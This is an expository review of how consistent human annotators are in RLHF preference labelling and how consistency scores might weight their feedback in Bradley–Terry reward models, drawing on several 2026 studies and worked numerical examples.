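# Coherence of Human Preferences as a Basis for Weighting Annotator Feedback in Reward Modelling

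## Preference feedback, reward models and the meanings of coherence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which responses are better. The people who make these judgements, called annotators, typically see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

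Annotators often contradict themselves. The same person may prefer one response on Monday and the other on Thursday, or change their choice when the two responses swap places on the screen. An annotator's coherence is how well their judgements fit together across such changes. Some researchers propose weighting feedback by coherence, so that consistent annotators influence the reward model more than erratic ones. Whether they should depends on what coherence is evidence of, and it is easy to confuse agreeing with oneself, agreeing with other people, and being right.

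### From a comparison to a score

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Developers use preference judgements largely because questions like this have no set answer, and because most people find it easier to pick the better poem than to write one. Some interfaces ask how much better the winner is, or allow a tie. But Lambert notes that nearly everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes the distinction between slight and strong preferences.

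Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. Annotators rank responses by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Where several people have ranked the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developer then trains a reward model on the result and, finally, uses it to fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it raises much the same questions about annotators.

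The step from choices to scores relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, so the scale has no natural zero.

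Training runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to the scores that best explain them. For any set of scores, the probability of all the choices together is the product of the probabilities of each, assuming that the choices are independent. The best scores make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the best fit into the lowest number, which gives the training loss:

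$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

with $y_i^{+}$ the chosen response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one. A choice to which the reward model had given a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the loss. A choice to which it had given 10% adds 2.3, so surprises pull hardest on the scores.

This sum can include contradictory answers. Suppose that A beats B in three comparisons out of four. The loss on those four answers alone is lowest when the predicted chance that A wins is 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the answers split two and two, the gap is zero. The loss is the same whether four people disagreed, giving one answer each, or one person contradicted themselves by giving all four on different days.

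### Where an annotator's weight enters

That sum does not include who made each choice. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers averaged the loss over these comparisons and included no term for the contractor who made them.

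To weight annotators, a developer sorts the comparisons by person and multiplies each person's part of the loss by a number:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a w_a \sum_{i \in D_a} -\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $D_a$ is the set of comparisons that annotator $a$ made and $w_a$ is that annotator's weight. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a loss of this form, with a score for the annotator's consistency as the weight. Setting every $w_a$ to 1 restores the ordinary loss. Setting one of them to 0 removes that person altogether, which is filtering. (A weight can also attach to each comparison instead of each person, as in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).)

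Weighting every comparison equally does not give annotators equal influence, because someone who judged 1,000 pairs contributes ten times as many terms to the ordinary loss as someone who judged 100.

Changing $w_a$ can change which response scores higher. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B, and six prefer A. With equal weights, the best-fitting gap is $\log(6/4)$, about 0.4 in A's favour. If the six who chose A did badly on a consistency test and the developer halves their weight, the weighted tally becomes three against four. The gap becomes $\log(3/4)$, about −0.3, so B scores higher. The language model will then learn to write more like B, even though no annotator has changed their preference.

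### What the procedure takes for granted

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the response in front of them, that the annotation task captures it, and that pooling answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. These assumptions are reasonable if annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. A comparison between code that runs and code that crashes probably meets these conditions, but a choice between two equally polite greetings may not, since the annotator has to pick one even if they have no preference. Even when annotators do have preferences, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting.

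The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgements under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and reasonable annotators may disagree.

Using a single score also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, since people's preferences are not always transitive. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. By this theorem, one numerical utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity. Lambert thinks annotators' preferences satisfy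 essentially none of these axioms.

The Bradley–Terry model allows an annotator to answer the same comparison differently on different occasions. If an annotator has a 75% chance of choosing A, they will give the same answer in two independent trials only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). At 95%, the figure rises to about 90%. An annotator who happens to receive many close pairs will therefore look less consistent than a colleague with easy ones. The standard model cannot account for inconsistency that depends on something other than the responses, such as their position on the screen.

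### Forms of coherence

A single click is not enough to tell whether an annotator has a preference. A researcher can check by asking again with an irrelevant detail changed and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues define four tests of this kind, and choice theory adds another test, transitivity.

The simplest is repetition. An annotator prefers the shorter of two explanations of inflation in March, sees the same pair again in April, and either does or does not choose the shorter one. Repeat agreement is the share of repeated items on which the answer stays the same:

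$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1)=r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

In this formula, $r_a(x,c)$ is annotator $a$'s response (not a reward) to item $x$ on occasion $c$, $X_{\text{rep}}$ is the set of repeated items, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An annotator who guesses between two options scores about 0.5. Requiring an exact match is too strict for ratings from 0 to 100, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a tolerance of, for example, 15 points.

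A test of coherence under rewording changes a question's phrasing but keeps its content. An annotator would fail it by preferring a cautious reply to "How many of these tablets can I take in a day?" and a blunt reply to "What is the daily limit for these tablets?" However, the researcher has to decide that the two wordings are equivalent, and the test will penalize an annotator who notices a difference that the researcher missed.

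Swapping the two responses is a cleaner test. An annotator who always clicks on the left has perfect repeat agreement as long as the layout stays fixed, but scores zero for coherence under swapping, since every swap reverses their choice. A guesser would again score about 0.5, so a score well below that suggests the annotator is following a bad rule rather than guessing.

Transitivity concerns chains of comparisons. If an annotator prefers a formal letter to a friendly one, the friendly one to a terse one, and the terse one to the formal one, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, because each letter would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley–Terry model goes further and fixes how strong the last preference should be: odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C imply 9 to 1 for A over C. Since single answers are partly chance, even an annotator who fits the model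 exactly will complete a circle on about 11% of such triples, and on a quarter of them when all three responses are equally good. One circle proves little. Researchers also need separate pairs to see any circles at all, because an annotator who puts four responses in order, as the InstructGPT contractors did, cannot produce one within that list. (A majority can go round in a circle even when every member is transitive, a pattern that Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, discuss under its usual name, a Condorcet cycle.)

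The loosest test compares an annotator's judgements on different items that involve the same value. For example, an annotator might reward frank criticism of a student's essay but also reward flattery of a weak business plan. Ghafouri and colleagues would measure this kind of coherence by the correlation between answers to items on the same dimension, which here is candour. The annotator may have no settled view about candour, or they may think that a student who asked for criticism should get it and a nervous founder should not. In the second case, their judgements follow a consistent principle that the researcher did not test for.

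### Coherence, agreement and accuracy

All these tests compare a person's judgements with each other. Agreement between annotators compares the judgements of different people, and accuracy compares judgements with the target the training is meant to capture, if there is one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) separately measures how closely annotators matched one another, how closely each matched their own earlier ratings when a pair was shown again in reversed order, and how each handled catch items in which the two responses were identical.

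An example with three invented annotators shows why the separation matters. Anna, Ben and Clara judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions about medicines. In each pair one answer is correct and the other contains an error, and in 80 of the pairs the answer with the error sounds more confident. Anna knows the subject and always picks the correct answer. Ben always picks the more confident answer, a habit that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of in human labellers. Clara half-remembers her pharmacology, and each time she sees a pair she has a 70% chance of picking the correct answer, regardless of her earlier choices. Their average scores are as follows.

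| | Repeat agreement | Accuracy | Agreement with Anna | Agreement with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 100% | – | 20% |
| Ben | 100% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Clara | 58% | 70% | 70% | 38% |

A developer cannot use repeat agreement to distinguish Anna from Ben, and more repetition will not help. If Clara judges every pair nine times and the developer takes her most frequent answer, her accuracy rises to about 90%, because her errors are noise and partly cancel. Ben's accuracy stays at 20% however often he answers, because his errors are systematic and do not cancel. Agreement between annotators is not a safe substitute either, because a team whose members all answered as Ben does would agree perfectly.

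People can also disagree even when each of them is coherent and has a reasonable case. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes data in which several internally consistent interpretations coexist. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, and so will one who always takes it to mean "comforting". When a task has no answer key, accuracy may be impossible to score, but coherence can still be measured. Shvets (2026) uses this in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, which studies how well one reader reproduces their own earlier reading of Sumerian myths. Much of the appeal of coherence for RLHF is that measuring it requires no answer key, which is also why a high score is easy to over-interpret.

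If the developer weights Anna, Ben and Clara by their repeat agreement, at 1, 1 and 0.58, the correct answer's expected share of the weighted vote falls from 57% to 54% on the 80 pairs where confidence misleads. In a team of nine annotators like Anna, one like Ben and ten like Clara, the same rule raises it from 80% to 83%. In this simple setting, the weighting helps when the coherent annotators, taken together, are right more often than the less coherent ones, and the developer cannot determine that from repeat agreement alone.

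Weights can also rest on grounds other than accuracy. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, in which case Ben's steadiness is no help if he steadily departs from what the developer would have said. They may supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, in which case coherence matters to the extent that it improves the evidence. Or they may have authority as members of a representative group, whose judgements count because of who they are, and it is hard to see why a representative who wavers should have 0.58 of a vote. Someone might also hold that coherence is a requirement of reason in its own right, so that Clara's judgements have a defect that Ben's lack even where nobody can say who is correct. A developer therefore has to choose whether Anna and Ben should count for more than Clara, and on what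 ground. The same choice arises for groups if the annotators of one country or profession turn out steadier than those of another.

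## How coherent annotators are, and how this is measured

Most preference datasets contain no evidence about whether their annotators are coherent, because each annotator sees each pair only once. More data of the same kind would not help, since judgements about different prompts cannot conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two datasets they studied partly because, in the more widely used ones, the same person rarely rates the same response twice.

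A developer who wants to measure coherence has to plan for it before collecting the data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators judge 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, so that they cannot answer from memory. In their example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgement, and repeating 5% of the items adds a modest $250 to the $5,000 budget.

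### Asking the same question twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it knows about them, includes a small test of whether annotators repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair was written with access to their personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%).

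That is lower than one might expect, since participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Where participants had first called a response "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 cases out of 29 (58.6%). Where they had called it "much better", they did so in 34 out of 46 (73.9%). With so few cases, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. But in about a quarter of the "much better" cases, participants no longer preferred the same response three days later. Some of them may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than reversing their choice. The researchers then used only the "much better" comparisons to test their models.

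A figure like 68% looks like a verdict on the annotators, but it depends just as much on the pairs, since close pairs lower repeat agreement even for someone who fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly:

| Chance of choosing the favoured response | Score gap | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 52% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 82% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 90.5% |

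Repeat agreement is a poor way to detect weak preferences, because an annotator with a real 60–40 leaning looks almost the same as one who guesses. To compare annotators fairly, a developer can give them all the same repeated pairs, or compare each person's repeat agreement with the level expected from the score gaps in the pairs they saw.

Small samples cause a separate problem. If an annotator repeats 68% of their choices over $n$ pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

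$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{n}}$$

With 20 pairs the margin is about 20 points, so the annotator's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 88%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeated items per annotator to estimate consistency reliably, but that seems too few if the estimate will be used as a weight. Suppose 20 annotators all have a true rate of 68% and each repeats 20 pairs. Chance alone will typically spread their scores from about 49% to 87%, so a developer who weights them by those scores will give some more weight than others even though they are equally consistent. With 100 repeats, the number each annotator gets in the budget example, the margin falls to about 9 points. A margin of 5 points requires more than 330 repeats.

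### Swapping the order and changing the words

Repeating a comparison with a fixed layout can also make a habit look like a preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a well-known experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. An annotator who has no view about two responses but picks the one on the right 80% of the time will repeat their choice 68% of the time if the layout stays the same. So will an annotator with a real 80–20 preference between the responses. If the responses swap places, the first annotator will choose the same response only 32% of the time.

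Repeats in reversed order avoid this problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used them to measure how consistently annotators rated the similarity of two responses. On three sets of ratings, annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16, 18 and 19 cases out of 24. The lowest rate, 67%, is close to the result of the three-day study but represents much better agreement, because someone who picks at random from a five-point scale will match their own earlier rating only 20% of the time.

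Ghafouri and colleagues tested how sensitive annotators' ratings are to wording, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for near-duplicates. They used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and kept pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 (identical lists score 1). They found seven such pairs, and 673 cases in which one annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 240 cases (35.7%).

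This count is hard to interpret, because similar prompts can deserve different ratings. The researchers judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In one of the other four, one prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The researchers expected annotators to rate the question about personal details as more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators did rate the more harmful prompt at least 16 points higher in 106 cases across these four pairs, a difference large enough to count among the 240 "inconsistencies". (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definition would put more than 240 cases over the cut-off.) Embedding similarity is also only a rough guide to meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, which used a different embedding model, its correlation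 with people's judgements of whether two responses meant the same was only 0.417.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The most extreme case involved two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator gave 100 to the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 0 to the version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

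The averages suggest that wording shifted ratings in a common direction for some pairs but not others. The reactor prompts received an average rating of 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. This shift is systematic bias if the prompts are equivalent, but a sensible response if one sounds more like sabotage. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, so individual differences largely cancelled out, as noise would. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper recommends independent validation.

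### Counting circles

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's comparisons for transitivity instead of asking the same question twice. This may require no extra work from an annotator who has already compared several responses to the same prompt in pairs.

The standard method comes from Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who published it in 1940. An annotator compares every pair among $n$ responses, without ties, and response $i$ wins $a_i$ of its comparisons. The number of circular triads, which are sets of three responses whose preferences go round in a circle, is

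$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{a_i}{2}$$

The first term is the number of ways to pick three responses. In a non-circular triple, exactly one response beats the other two. A response that wins $a_i$ comparisons does this in $\binom{a_i}{2}$ triples, one for each pair of responses it beats. Adding these up over all responses counts every non-circular triple once, and the remaining triples are circular.

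Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency compares $d$ with the largest number of circular triads that $n$ responses allow:

$$\zeta = 1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d_{\max} = \begin{cases}(n^3-n)/24 & n \text{ odd}\\ (n^3-4n)/24 & n \text{ even}\end{cases}$$

The coefficient of consistence is 1 when an annotator's choices contain no circles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) and 0 when they contain as many as possible. Suppose an annotator compares five cover letters in all ten pairs, and the letters win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are ten triples. In an orderly triple, one letter beats the other two, and counting these triples by their winning letter gives $3+3+1+0+0=7$. The other three are circles, so $d=3$. The maximum for five letters is 5, so the coefficient is $1-3/5=0.4$.

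A score of 0.4 for five letters is slightly worse than the average for random choices. If choices are random, each triple has a one in four chance of being circular, which gives an average of 2.5 circles among five letters and a coefficient of 0.5. Someone who tosses a coin for all ten comparisons also has about a 12% chance of completing no circles and getting a perfect score. With nine letters and 36 comparisons, that chance falls below one in 100,000, so the test is much more informative for longer lists. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer to see labels on maps, calculated the coefficient for each participant with software that also gives the number of circles to expect from random choices. A developer should also report how annotators' results compare with random choices.

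*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recommends the coefficient as a check on rankings because it needs no comparisons beyond those that produced the ranking. However, a low score does not show what went wrong. Circles are common when the items are similar, as *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) notes, so close responses will lower this measure just as they lower repeat agreement. The annotator may also have changed criteria. In an example from *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, someone makes three reasonable judgements that form a circle, preferring one sentence to a second and the second to a third for grammar, but the third to the first for fluency.

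*The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* points out that participants can agree closely with each other and still be individually inconsistent, if they share the same circular preferences (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). A developer who checked only agreement between annotators would miss this inconsistency.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large dataset of preferences between long answers, explains that even having three answers to the same question may not be enough to test transitivity. If an annotator prefers B to both A and C, no choice between A and C can create a cycle, so the triple can't reveal an inconsistency. How to interpret a published rate of intransitivity therefore depends on which triples were counted. An annotator choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all fully compared triples, but in half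 of those where the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties creates new kinds of inconsistent triple and raises the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four items from two to four. For example, an annotator might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. Anyone who cannot detect small differences will eventually do this, and it seems harsh to penalise them for it.

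A low count of circles also does not guarantee that a scoring model fits the comparisons. In the simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), the Kendall and Babington Smith test, which uses three items at a time, had limited power to detect lack of fit. A method that combined information from all the comparisons did substantially better.

### Comparing related items

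Testing whether an annotator applies the same values to different items requires no repeats at all, but it involves the strongest assumptions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, using labels on which three language models agreed. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they measured how widely the ratings varied, and divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same size from that person's ratings:

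$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do overall. A ratio well below 1 means the ratings cluster by theme, which the researchers take as a sign of structured or stable preferences. Most annotators averaged below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators that a developer could remove.

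This ratio may not measure coherence. A theme can contain both trivial and dangerous prompts, and a careful annotator should rate them differently. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 95, in line with how dangerous they are, and another gives all five a 60 without much thought. The careless annotator's ratings have zero variation and therefore a perfect ratio.

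If one accepts the measure, though, a single weight per annotator would miss most of the variation in the ratio. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between annotators account for a variance of 0.008, differences between themes for 0.036, and everything else for 0.026. Only about a ninth of the variation is therefore between people, while about half is between themes. A single weight would treat an annotator as equally reliable on every subject, even though some subjects produce erratic ratings from nearly everyone.

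### No preference, or one made on the spot

The other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, PRISM, consists of people's ratings of chatbot responses in conversation, and it does contain some exact repeats. The researchers first compared similar items rated by the same person, this time with a similarity threshold of 0.90, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In a robustness check with the same threshold but a far larger pool, they found that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent. The estimate for PRISM therefore depends heavily on which pairs are included.

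Both numbers probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The researchers examined the 136 pairs and found identical prompts in 135 but identical responses in only 65. In more than half of the apparent inconsistencies, then, an annotator had given different scores to different responses, as annotators should. Requiring that the same model had written both responses left 44 pairs, in which an annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. These are real changes of score, but calculating a rate would also require the number of exact repeats on which the scores stayed close.

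Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two ideas from behavioural science to explain such changes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. He suggested that many respondents had no stable attitude to report. Later researchers argued that people without an opinion still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

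The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. This could explain why people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale, or why they react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference contains some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about, but the person may answer differently if asked again.

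Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories, and sort the 44 cases as follows.

| Category | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgement assembled on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
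| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

The 57% is a share of only 44 cases, which the researchers had selected because the scores were inconsistent. It is not the share of non-attitudes among all the annotators' judgements, or even among their repeated judgements.

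The classification is also a matter of judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. They considered features such as the type of content, the quality of the response and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, and then decided which category fitted best. They treat it as evidence for the categories that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, turned out to be non-attitudes. But they had classified cases as non-attitudes largely because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so the result is close to circular. The "Hello" example has other possible explanations. Someone might give a greeting 50 because it is unremarkable and 100 because it does everything a greeting should. That person is using the scale in two ways, and might still choose consistently between two greetings. (The 10 is harder to explain.)

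The difference between non-attitudes and weak preferences matters for weighting, but repeat agreement is a poor way to detect it. Suppose two annotators both repeat 68% of their choices. Dana has a mild preference on every pair and picks her favoured response 80% of the time. Eli has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. If a researcher asks about every pair three times, each annotator gives three identical answers on 52% of pairs, so the researcher still can't tell them apart. Their results differ only when the researcher asks a fourth time: Dana's answers are all identical on 41% of pairs and Eli's on 44%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 2,000 pairs, each judged four times.

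A developer should treat these two people differently. All of Dana's answers contain some information, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a preference that holds 75% of the time can be defensible. Most of Eli's answers contain none, but the remaining 36% are more informative than any of Dana's. Giving both people the same reduced weight would discount Eli's good answers and still give some weight to his random ones. It would be simpler to let annotators say that they are unsure, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Eli could then mark the pairs on which he has no preference, if he knows which they are.

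### When annotators miss a swap

Annotators may not know how coherent their own preferences are. Wu's experiment tested whether they would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For half of the comparisons, a new page then showed the response they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the 20, the page secretly presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

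Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu regards the new result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences during the task and may not have the stable preferences that RLHF assumes.

But the experiment does not show that the first choice was unstable, because nobody asked the participants to choose again. Someone can have a firm preference and a poor memory for text. They might read two paragraphs about Columbus, prefer the more detailed one, and then fail to notice that the next page shows the other. The page had no A or B label and did not show the responses side by side. If they saw both paragraphs again the next day, they might well make the same choice.

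Participants' written explanations give some support to this reading. In 69 of the 200 swapped trials, the explanation matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. One participant praised details about Columbus that appeared only in the original choice. In 42 trials the explanation matched the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to trace to either. Among undetected swaps with a traceable explanation, 62% of explanations therefore matched the original choice. The 42 trials in which someone defended the response they had rejected are better evidence for Wu's view, but they are not decisive, because a person can name a real strength of a response and still prefer the alternative.

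The 91% may also exaggerate how little people noticed. Language models coded the explanations, and they counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one they had selected. Complaining that it was poor did not count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected to any of them. Swaps are also easier to miss when the two responses are similar in quality, which may have been true of many pairs, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

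The experiment undermines the use of written explanations as a check on annotators, since people can fluently explain choices they never made. The 91% figure should not be treated as an error rate for training labels, because the participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation software does not secretly reverse choices.

Wu leaves repeat testing to future work. A follow-up could ask the same participants to judge both the swapped and unswapped pairs again a few days later. If they returned to their original choices equally often whether or not they had missed a swap, missing one would be a poor measure of how stable their preferences are. If they returned less often after missing a swap, the swap might have changed their minds. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about people's choices between faces influenced their later choices.

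## Turning a consistency score into a training weight

Weighting annotators by coherence makes sense only if incoherent labels damage the reward model. Large numbers of such labels do damage it, although the metric developers usually watch barely changes.

### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. Before training, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the pairs, ranging from 0% to 50%. Wu tracked the reward margin (the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses) and pairwise accuracy (how often the chosen response scores higher).

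According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy changed little. Swapping 10% of labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose A beats B in 90% of clean labels. If 16.3% of labels are swapped at random, A still wins 77% of the time. The best-fitting score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still scores higher, so accuracy does not change. With unlimited data, randomly swapping fewer than half the labels would shrink the gaps without changing the order of any pair. With limited data, some pairs do change order, and Wu found that the share of flipped preferences rose from 11% at 10% corruption to 44% at 50%. The correlation between scores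 and response length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped.

To see whether this affects what users get, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each corrupted reward model to choose its highest-scoring response from samples of different sizes. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the chosen responses. Choosing from a larger sample helped less as corruption rose, and at 50% the chosen responses were no better than random ones. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with sample size, so a developer looking only at those would have seen steady improvement.

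These thresholds are not directly comparable with real annotators' error rates, because they count only the errors Wu added to HH-RLHF. The dataset already contained errors (its researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of pairs). If people repeat 68% of their choices, and their preferences are equally strong on every pair, they depart from their own favoured response about 20% of the time. That figure is past the halving point for the smaller model, but it includes all of an annotator's departures, not just added ones. A small score gap is also the right result when an annotator wavers because two responses are nearly equal.

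Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their margin. Swapping the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, 23% of preferences flipped in the first case and 40% in the second. Wu considers this worrying because judgements are least stable on close pairs. However, an annotator with no view on a close pair will pick each response about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. That is closer to systematic bias than to indecision, which should do less harm. The experiment does suggest that the harm depends heavily on which labels are wrong, and a single weight for each annotator cannot account for this.

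### Multiplying by a consistency score

The most direct way to use coherence is to measure it and multiply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining an annotator's scores on repetition, rewording, order and related items into one number:

$$\text{Reliability}_a = g(\text{Temp}_a,\ \text{Frame}_a,\ \text{Order}_a,\ \text{Cross}_a)$$

This number replaces $w_a$ in the weighted loss. The paper offers three choices for $g$: a weighted average, the minimum of the four, or a staged check, first of repetition and then of rewording.

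The method of combining the scores can change an annotator's weight substantially. Suppose an annotator scores 0.9 on repetition, 0.8 on rewording, 0.4 on order and 0.7 on related items. With an equal average, her weight is 0.7, because her higher scores on the other measures offset her habit of clicking on one side. With the minimum, it is 0.4. She would pass the staged check unless the developer added a third stage for order.

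Using the minimum score underrates annotators when tests are short, because chance can pull any one score down. Someone whose true rate is 80% on four tests of 20 items each will have a lowest score of about 71% on average. The fourth score is a correlation, so it can also be negative. A negative multiplier would train the reward model to predict the opposite of that annotator's answers, so a developer needs to raise negative scores to zero.

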